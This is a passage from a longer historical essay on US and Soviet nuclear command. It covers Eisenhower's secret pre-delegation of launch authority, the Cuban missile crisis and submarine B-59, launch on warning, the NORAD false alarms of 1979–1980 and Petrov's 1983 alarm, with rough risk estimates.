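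His questions had some effect. An earlier draft had let commanders strike any part of the Soviet and Chinese forces, but the December version barred them from pursuing attackers into the Soviet Union unless the United States itself was under attack.

The plan included other limits from early on. According to Wellerstein's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), a February 1957 draft ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, allowed only as many as were necessary, and required an immediate report to the president. Under the final instructions, the authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor. The instructions also required commanders to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

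The Atlantic commander's copy, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, shows how he was supposed to do that. If he lost contact, he had to try every available means of communication, and he could assume that the United States had come under attack only when all of them had failed. But lost contact is weak evidence of an attack. In November 1961 the failure of one relay station in Colorado cut Strategic Air Command off from its early-warning radars, and bomber crews prepared for take-off before headquarters established that nothing had happened. The Atlantic instructions provided a way to correct such a mistake with bombers, since the commander had to warn crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, but missiles could not be recalled.

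### Why air defence had the loosest rules

The clearest summary of the whole scheme dates from September 1964, six months after Johnson had approved an updated version. Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, described four situations to Johnson:

| Situation | Contact with the president | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
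| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Not needed if the delay would make defence impossible | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not needed if the delay would make defence impossible | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US that has already happened | Every effort required | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort that did not endanger the commander's own forces | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

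Time explains part of the difference, because a bomber that gets through cannot be shot down afterwards. Bundy also attributed it to Eisenhower's view that using nuclear weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces. The Killian panel had calculated that all the air-defence warheads together would have about the explosive power of one strategic weapon, and dismissed their fallout as inconsequential. In July 1957 five Air Force officers stood in the Nevada desert while an air-defence rocket exploded 18,000 feet above them, to show that people on the ground would be safe.

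This reasoning accounts for the harm from each use but not for how often the weapons might be used by mistake. According to the historian Christopher Bright, air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal by 1961. He suggests that they may have been among the most dangerous because so many units had them and could fire them without asking permission. Other commanders might also have mistaken a warhead exploding over the United States for the start of a Soviet attack.

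### Always and never

In his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Most measures that help achieve one aim undermine the other. A lock that opens only with a code from Washington prevents a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it also prevents a loyal officer from retaliating after Washington has been destroyed.

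Pre-delegation favours "always", and a rough calculation shows the risk it adds. Eisenhower expected six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. Suppose there were seven, each with a 50% chance of surviving a surprise attack able to retaliate and a 0.1% chance per year of using the permission wrongly.

| Commanders with permission | Chance that at least one can retaliate | Chance of wrongful use in a year |
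|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.7% |

The seventh commander adds less than one percentage point to the chance of retaliation but as much danger as the first. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the commanders act independently, which would be wrong if one false report reached all of them. Still, the example is some reason to think Eisenhower was right to resist spreading the authority further down the chain of command.

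Just after taking office in January 1961, Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president (National Security Archive, *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, 1998). Kennedy let Eisenhower's instructions stand. According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), he did not want to overturn a major military decision by the man who had commanded the D-Day landings. In June 1962 Kennedy did order coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces, which made unauthorized use harder.

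### A permission that almost nobody knew about

Eisenhower kept pre-delegation secret, though he could have used it as a public threat, telling Moscow that destroying Washington would not prevent retaliation. Each commander who read the instructions had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that if the instructions leaked, allies would try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their soil or even expel American forces. The State Department also thought the president's apparent control over the weapons was a great political advantage.

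The air-defence permission became public. In 1957 a magazine asked General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, whether he needed the president's approval to fire an atomic rocket. Partridge replied that the president had already given it for use against hostile aircraft. When *The New York Times* repeated this a year later, the Pentagon tightened its rules against discussing the subject. The wider instructions stayed secret until the 1980s.

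During the 1964 election campaign Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, brought up pre-delegation, and Johnson answered in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him privately that the claim was open to "the charge of deception" and that he should admit to instructions for special contingencies, but Johnson never corrected it.

A secret permission, like the secret commitment in the model of false triggers, cannot do much to deter. The instructions did make retaliation more likely if deterrence failed. Soviet planners may have guessed that such instructions existed, and Partridge had given them reason to, but there is no evidence that they held back because of it. In Burr's reading, Eisenhower tolerated the risk mainly because he thought Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves.

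### Cuba and the general's warheads

On 22 October 1962, Kennedy announced a naval blockade to force Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Two days later, Strategic Air Command went to a state of readiness one step short of war, which brought Eisenhower's instructions closer to use than they had ever been.

The best-documented argument over advance permission was about Florida, where the rules allowed only conventional anti-aircraft warheads. General John Gerhart, the head of North American air defence, reminded the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he already had authority to use nuclear ones, and argued that it was "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability" if Soviet bombers came from Cuba. The Joint Chiefs upheld the restriction unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. An officer in their war room then confirmed that sites outside Florida had hardly any conventional warheads for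 the same type of missile. Crews at those sites would therefore have had almost nothing to fire if ordered to hold back their nuclear warheads.

Besides the missiles that Kennedy had discovered, Moscow had sent General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, nearly a hundred smaller nuclear warheads for short-range Luna rockets, coastal cruise missiles and light bombers. He could have used these against an American invasion fleet or troops on the beaches.

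Whether Pliyev had permission to do so is still in dispute. In 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the planners of the deployment, told a conference in Havana that Pliyev could have fired the Luna rockets on his own authority if the Americans had landed and he could not reach Moscow. A draft order from September 1962, which came to light later, set the same conditions, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had never signed it. Gribkov maintained that Khrushchev had given Pliyev the permission in person that summer, but no written record of that conversation has settled the matter.

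If the permission existed, it ended when the crisis began. On 22 October, hours before Kennedy's speech, Malinovsky cabled Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October a second cable forbade him to use any nuclear weapon without an order from Moscow. Khrushchev's government thus withdrew authority when an invasion seemed most likely, which is the situation pre-delegation is meant for. It evidently feared an unwanted nuclear war more than losing a battle in Cuba.

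A cable could not physically stop anyone from firing. Also on 27 October, two of Pliyev's deputies could not reach him, so they ordered a missile crew on their own authority to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, killing its pilot. The missile was conventional, but Bundy had warned Kennedy about just this kind of behaviour.

The smaller warheads did nothing to discourage an invasion, because Washington did not know about them. American aircraft had photographed Luna launchers, but officials could not tell whether the launchers had nuclear warheads. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, learned thirty years later that they did.

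### What happened on the submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October American ships and aircraft had cornered one of them, B-59, and were dropping small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside was above 45°C and men were fainting. The officers had no reliable contact with Moscow and followed the crisis through snatches of American radio.

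Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, gave the best-known account of what followed. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, the submarine is still under water when an unusually strong explosion convinces the crew that the end has come. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouts that war may already have started and orders the nuclear torpedo readied. He then controls himself and, after consulting brigade chief of staff Vasily Arkhipov and deputy political officer Ivan Maslennikov, decides to surface.

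Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in an interview reported by the National Security Archive (2022) that the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower at night, saw searchlights and gunfire, and thought that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, and Arkhipov, who had seen that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back, so the order never reached the torpedo officer.

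Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. His account, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, describes aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower and firing more than 300 shells. The written orders allowed a captain to use conventional weapons if he came under armed attack, so his permission to fire depended on whether the gunfire counted as an attack. Arkhipov said that a captain might have dived by instinct after the first burst, and that once under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at the submarine or past it. But the searchlights had blinded Savitsky, who could not give an order until he could see again, and by then it was clear that the shots were going wide. Arkhipov did not mention the nuclear torpedo or any part he had played in calming the captain.

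Orlov and Ketov disagree about where the submarine was and what provoked Savitsky. Neither saw the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was not on board. Other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order, and the report that the commanders drafted in December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59. That omission is weak evidence that nothing happened, since the commanders had reason to hide an incident, and Arkhipov was plainly angry that the story had come out. The Archive interprets Arkhipov's talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo, but the talk confirms only the confusion and the danger of a misreading, not that Savitsky gave the order.

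Savitsky, exhausted and cut off, most likely called for the torpedo and very soon changed his mind, either on his own or because Arkhipov persuaded him. How close the crew came to firing is unknown. The popular story adds a vote: in The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), for example, the captain and the political officer agree to launch, and Arkhipov has a third vote only because he happens to be aboard. Orlov describes a consultation, but his account, Ketov's and Arkhipov's all lack any mention of a formal vote or veto.

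Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that bad communications and failing equipment might have led the Soviet captains, more than once, to consider using nuclear weapons. Orlov thought that, with men and machines under such strain, an accident was a greater danger than an unauthorised launch.

In all of these versions, a few seconds or minutes of human hesitation mattered. A device set to fire after explosions near the hull and a loss of contact with Moscow would have fired on a false alarm. Savitsky could look again, and another officer could argue with him. The same freedom makes a threat less binding when a human delegate has to carry it out, because an enemy can hope that he will refuse or wait. Some delegates don't wait, as the deputies who shot down the U-2 showed. People are probably safer than a machine, but how much safer depends on who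 they are and what they can see.

### Whether later presidents narrowed the permission

The crisis seems to have changed McNamara's mind about pre-delegation. In January 1963 he told colleagues that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended the updated instructions to Johnson, who understood them to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

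On 14 October 1968, the new secretary of defence, Clark Clifford, proposed the first clear narrowing of the instructions, which by then had the code name Furtherance. Tom Johnson's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record Clifford saying that if the president was dead or missing and the United States came under attack, commanders had orders for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was small or accidental, or if only one of the two countries was responsible. He proposed that commanders should be able to make a limited response against one country, and should answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and President Johnson approved them the next day.

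Bundy's summary four years earlier had named only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation. Either he had simplified, or the plans that commanders would have carried out went further than the president had been told.

Burr (2012) notes in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the available documents do not explain what a limited response would have been, and that nobody outside the government knows whether Richard Nixon changed the instructions again. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said he had heard that Nixon renewed them with modifications. According to a 1977 New Zealand news agency report, NZPA's *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’*, Ellsberg also claimed that some field commanders as junior as majors had held presidential authority to order a nuclear attack. If so, the authority had spread far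 beyond the six or seven men Eisenhower had in mind. Studies by Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst, indicate that some pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s.

Later statements suggest tighter control. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) recounts how the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, suggested in 1994 scrapping the briefcases that let each president order a launch. Bill Clinton objected that they helped ensure only an elected civilian could make the decision. Hayes (2026), in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*, describes a 2017 email in which the command's lawyers base the authority to release nuclear weapons on the law of presidential succession. Plans to keep a lawful successor alive and in contact may have replaced the old permissions. But Johnson also told the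 public that he alone was in control, when his commanders had written permission to act without him.

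## Launch on warning and the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Eisenhower's instructions dealt with the danger that a surprise attack would kill the president before he could order retaliation. The same attack might destroy American missiles in their silos before anyone could fire them. Launching on warning gets the missiles out of their silos in time, but the president has to decide while the enemy's warheads are still in flight.

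The alternative to launch on warning is riding out an attack, which means retaliating only after warheads have exploded. A government that waits knows that the attack is real, but it can use only the weapons that survive. Submarines at sea and bombers already in the air would mostly survive, so the argument for launch on warning mainly concerns missiles in silos. Bombers can take off on warning without starting a war because commanders can recall them, unlike missiles.

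### From detection to impact

In 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated a series of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980) describes a system in which satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors and ground radars tracked the missiles themselves. Each kind of sensor was a check on the other, because a natural event that looks like a rocket motor to a satellite is unlikely to produce a radar track as well.

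The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, collected all the warning data. It sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre in Maryland. Those three also received some data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. Data from the northern radars, which watched for intercontinental missiles, reached them only through NORAD.

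If something looked threatening, the four command posts held a conference call. Duty officers handled the lowest level, a Missile Display Conference. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by 1980.

This is a rough timeline for an attack by intercontinental missiles, based on American figures from the 1970s and 1980s:

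| Minutes after launch | What happens | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect the rocket motors | Duty officers judge whether the signals look like missiles |
| 2–10 | Command posts compare their data | NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat, and bomber crews may start their engines |
| 10–20 | Northern radars pick up the missiles about 15 minutes before impact | The president has perhaps three to seven minutes to choose a response |
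| About 23 | Missiles launched on a later order may not be high enough to escape the explosions | Launch crews check the order and carry it out |
| 30 | Warheads land | |

Even the time needed to launch is in dispute. In the mid-1970s analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, calculated that sending the order would take four minutes and that the crews would need another eleven to carry it out, together using up half the warning time. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in those years, told the National Security Archive (2019) that the crews needed three minutes at most.

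A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast leaves much less time to respond. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, a military aide at the White House, to report a missile launched from the sea off Oregon. Odom later wrote that he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

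In 1981, Pentagon analysts examined a case in which submarine missiles would hit the command system three and a half minutes after the first one broke the surface. They found no combination of equipment and procedures that left enough time to assess the warning, make a decision and send the order, so launch on warning worked worst against the kind of attack most likely to kill the president.

### How the United States acquired the option

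Launch on warning was proposed before the equipment for it existed. In June 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner told Eisenhower that heat sensors could give enough warning to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. A year later officials on the National Security Council's planning board objected that missiles could not be recalled, so nobody should launch them solely on information from a warning system. They wanted sensors that would detect nuclear explosions.

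Robert McNamara took conflicting positions on launch on warning. In 1961 he assured a senator that fifteen minutes' warning was enough to confer with the president, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But according to a witness, he was furious when an Air Force general argued that warning satellites would make launch on warning possible. McNamara said that the United States would never do it while he was in office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived.

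Meanwhile the equipment arrived in stages. Radars in the far north began giving about fifteen minutes' warning in the early 1960s. In October 1962 the Air Force deployed its first Minuteman missiles, which burned solid fuel and could leave their silos within thirty seconds. Older missiles had needed up to fifteen minutes. Satellites added in the early 1970s roughly doubled the warning time. Blair recalls practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, although no president had then adopted it as policy.

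In 1969 Laurence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of radar were false, and that the new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. The White House used his figures to dismiss launch on warning as dangerous and irresponsible. The McDonnell Douglas analysts thought that using two systems that measured different things would solve the problem. They wrote that the chance of both giving matching false alarms at the same moment was infinitesimal.

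A simple calculation supports them, if the sensors are independent. Suppose that satellites and radars each produce one false alarm a year, at random, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. Their false alarms would then overlap about once in 26,000 years. But the calculation leaves out the computers that combine and relay the data, and those computers caused the worst American alarms.

By the late 1970s American officials feared that new Soviet missiles could destroy most of the Minuteman force. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, thought the ability to launch on warning would make such an attack unattractive. His analysts were less sure, and wrote in 1978 that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate but should not, as a matter of policy, have to. Brown went ahead, and a launch-under-attack option entered the American nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979. Burr's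 *Launch on Warning* (2001) contains the first official confirmation of this.

The name "launch under attack" was misleading. Some officials used it to mean waiting until sensors had detected a nuclear explosion, but the Joint Chiefs defined it as a launch after warning and before the first impact. The option at first covered only Minuteman missiles, and planners later added bombers and submarines.

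That autumn, Odom objected that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show whether the missile fields were under attack. He also pointed out that the option aimed largely at Soviet silos, which would be empty by then. If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the earlier missiles would destroy many of the new warheads before they reached their targets. Odom wanted Brown to cancel the option, but his memo probably never got beyond his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser.

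### Keeping Moscow guessing

American officials generally did not want to announce a policy of launch on warning. At a White House meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and Pentagon officials preferred that the Soviet Union never know whether the United States had one. Brent Scowcroft, then national security adviser, added that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational" on the subject. RAND analysts had likewise advised building the capability as a deterrent without declaring it. The Air Force planned to demonstrate the capability by firing a Minuteman missile from California in response to a satellite warning, but the deputy secretary of defense cancelled the test. Ronald Reagan later signed a directive under which the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but should leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it would do.

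Schelling's arithmetic gives some support to this policy of not promising to launch on warning, since even a small chance of nuclear retaliation should be enough to deter. Without a public and binding commitment to launch, the president can also wait when the warning looks doubtful.

Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the arms control talks of 1970, agreed that Soviet uncertainty might deter an attack, but thought a mistaken Soviet view of American policy was the greater danger. Another official warned Kissinger in 1971 that the ability to launch on warning could push either side into acting too soon in a crisis. The uncertainty is also convincing only if missiles stand ready and crews train to fire them quickly, which gives a president who receives a false warning the option to launch, whatever the declared policy is.

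The evidence that ambiguity deterred anyone is weak. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, told an American official in 1969 that if either side received warning, it would empty its silos without waiting. Soviet negotiators said much the same the next year, and one of their generals resented Smith's raising the question, because he thought any military man should know the answer. Unless they were bluffing, the Soviets evidently expected a quick launch years before the option entered the American war plan. And as Kissinger himself noted, American submarines and bombers could have retaliated even if every Minuteman had been lost.

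### Test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, when the launch-under-attack option had existed for 39 days, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Technicians had been testing the computers with a simulated attack, which had somehow entered the live warning display. Brown explained the incident to Carter in a report included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A separate computer for tests might have prevented the false alarm, but NORAD had asked for one and been refused for lack of funds.

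Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the false alarm was convincing. It had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos, and it appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400, while Brown mentioned more than 200 from submarines alone.

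Officers could identify the error only by checking the combined display against data coming straight from the sensors. Staff at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the two did not match. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment, with the false data on the live system for three of those minutes.

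By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the airborne command post from which the president was supposed to run a nuclear war, though neither the president nor Brown was on board. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to reassure, but he was writing a secret report to a president who could easily check it, so his version is more likely to be right.

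The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm from the American press, if not earlier, and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by newspaper reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting, and wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

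### The faulty chip

Seven months later, NORAD's computers began sending out false attacks again. Brown's memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), is the fullest account written within days of the events. Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, adds a chronology from inside NORAD. The table compares these alarms with the one in November:

| Alarm | Duration | What the screens showed | Forces that moved | Sensors that showed no attack |
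|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | 6 to 8 minutes | A full-scale attack by 1,400 missiles | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Satellites and radars |
| 28 May 1980 | 6 seconds | 2,020 missiles at Strategic Air Command, 9,000 at the backup centre | None | Satellites and radars |
| 3 June 1980 | 33 minutes | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles at Strategic Air Command; 200, then 220 at the Pentagon | Bomber and tanker crews started engines; the Pacific airborne command post took off; the president's taxied into position | Satellites and radars |
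| 6 June 1980 | 17 minutes | 2,000 missiles at Strategic Air Command, 6 at the Pentagon, 2,020 at the backup centre | Bomber and tanker crews started engines | Satellites and radars |

The cause was probably a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and the chip was randomly replacing some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed nothing unusual.

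The faulty-chip explanation has gaps. Random twos can turn 000 into 200 or 220, but not into 6 or 9,000, and NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in later tests. Carter put an exclamation mark next to the sentence in which Brown told him about the tests.

Most of the confusion occurred on 3 June. The analyst Pavel Podvig published a reconstruction of that night in 2023 on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the website he edits. The alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time, and two minutes later Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft. NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut down their engines. New numbers then appeared on the screens. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed, although nothing had exploded.

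NORAD called the data false at 2:40. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer still upgraded the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. Two minutes later the Pacific airborne command post took off, as its procedures required, and it stayed in the air for hours. Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer called the larger conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig finds this far too generous, since NORAD had already said several times that there was none.

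NORAD then installed a software trap to catch the error and returned its computers to the same configuration to find the cause. On the afternoon of 6 June the false data returned and got past the trap. Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false warnings. It kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

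The best-known story about these alarms has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the story to November 1979, partly because Gates mentioned an exercise tape. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better. That alarm began in the middle of the night, its numbers resembled those in the story, and Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call. Gates probably combined two alarms.

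### Brown's assurance

Brown told Carter in June 1980 that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" in response to such errors. Even if computers failed, he reasoned, people would read the data and stop anything dangerous. Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They thought the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the computers' information to be false. They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, since the aircraft could not have attacked without many more orders.

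No duty officer could launch a missile by following the procedures for an alarm, and in every case people who compared the screens with the sensors found the error within minutes. But the June alarms were easy to recognize as false. The numbers differed between command posts and followed no pattern, and there was no nuclear crisis at the time. The November alarm was harder to recognize because the false attack looked real, but officers identified it using data that had bypassed the faulty display.

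Podvig finds the events of June 1980 less reassuring. Officers had direct evidence that no attack was under way, but they kept following checklists that required them to take the numbers on the screen seriously. Their procedures assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any moment and made no allowance for an officer who did not trust the machine. He doubts that having a person in such a system guarantees anything. His criticism seems fair when applied to the delays, but the same officers never came close to recommending a launch.

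Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that they could have gone worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or if relations had been at breaking point. The Soviet Union did launch four submarine missiles in a training exercise on 15 March 1980, between the November and June alarms, and the apparent path of one led to a Threat Assessment Conference. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences about signals of possible threats to North America, about one every four days. If those signals came at random, an alarm lasting half an hour had about a 0.6% chance of coinciding with the start of another. Most of the signals were harmless and quickly explained, so the chance of a confusing overlap was lower.

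Precautions on one side could also alarm the other. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American crews preparing for war and begin preparing too, which might seem to confirm the original American warning. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Brown's assurance is also hard to reconcile with the option he had just put into the war plan. The option could deter an attack only if a president might really launch on warning, so safety depended on that president recognising every false warning within a few minutes. An officer who starts a bomber's engines by mistake can shut them down again, but the missile option leaves no time to correct an error. "No chance" was therefore too strong. Brown could more fairly have said that the system had caught every error so far and that none had reached the president.

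After June, NORAD gave the test message a different format and installed a display showing what it was sending to others. Strategic Air Command would no longer move its crews unless NORAD had at least medium confidence in the warning or the sensors' own data showed an attack. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, judged in 1981 that such measures should prevent the same errors, but it later still found incompatible computers in the warning system (GAO, 1985).

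Brown also worried that officers who had seen too many false alarms might ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have recognised a real attack if it had begun with a burst of meaningless data. Each safeguard that makes officers slower to believe a warning increases the risk that they will miss a real attack, and gives an attacker more hope of destroying the missiles on the ground.

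### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The Soviet Union's most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that controlled the warning satellites when the computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Physics Today reports that he later gave two reasons: the United States would hardly start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. The usual explanation is that a satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

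In an October 2022 article on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig disputes the popular story that Petrov saved the world because his superiors would have launched Soviet missiles if he had confirmed the alarm. He thinks the story wrongly assumes that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning, as the United States was. He has no doubt that Petrov gave an honest account and made a brave decision, because Petrov was contradicting a computer whose assessment of the signals was a source of pride for the system's designers.

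According to Podvig, Soviet strategy was to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. In the 1980s the government was moving towards firing while an attack was still arriving, but even then it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. The 1983 alarm went up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not have stopped it by himself. At least three higher command centres would have assessed it, ending with the General Staff. The most they could have done on a warning was issue the preliminary command, which would have made a later launch possible without launching anything.

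Blair, by contrast, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning system improved. American intelligence reported in the Carter years that up to 70% of Soviet intercontinental missiles could be ready to fire in about three minutes. But a force that intends to fire after the first explosions also has to be quick, so this speed doesn't show that the Soviets relied on launch on warning. Podvig's notes from Soviet papers describe a launch within two and a half to three minutes of surviving a strike.

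Podvig's account of the procedures is the more detailed one, and if it is right, a launch on Petrov's word alone was very unlikely. Podvig admits that nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack and the higher centres had believed him. Petrov probably spared his superiors some very dangerous minutes, and the system had several more chances to catch the error before anyone could fire. The Soviet Union had other, lesser-known false alarms, apparently including one in the 1970s caused by a training tape, much like the American one of 1979.

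At least one Russian alarm did reach the president. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Yeltsin said the next day he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The radars soon showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Good relations with the United States at the time must have made it easier to wait.

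### How likely is a war by false alarm?

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the risk that a false alarm would start such a war. They assumed that false alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate, which they estimated mainly from American records of conference calls in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They multiplied this rate by the chance that an alarm would get past each stage of checking and that leaders would respond by launching.

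If a false alarm could lead to war at any time, they put the risk at roughly 0.02% to 7% a year. If it could do so only during a crisis, the range was roughly 0.001% to 5%. These are 90% intervals, and they are wide because there are no data on the most important number, the chance that leaders would launch on a warning they believed. No American president is known to have faced that decision. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions, the Soviet share of the Cold War risk was close to zero.

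The absence of a nuclear war is modest evidence against the top of the range, since a risk of 7% a year would leave only an 11% chance of avoiding one for thirty years. The United States held four Threat Assessment Conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, or about 2.7 a year. In the earlier model of false triggers, a commitment stopped being worthwhile at a risk of 0.4% a year. To stay below that with alarms this frequent, people would have to stop more than 99.8% of those that led to a conference.

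### Who keeps the option today

The United States and Russia both still have the option to launch on warning in 2026. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman missiles in silos ready to launch. Under the official policy in the Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, it can launch them during an attack but does not rely on doing so, which is close to the position in Reagan's directive. In 2018, Vladimir Putin described a Russian policy of striking back on warning, according to the National Security Archive. The doctrine he approved in November 2024 lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Britain and France have less need for the option because they depend mainly on submarines.

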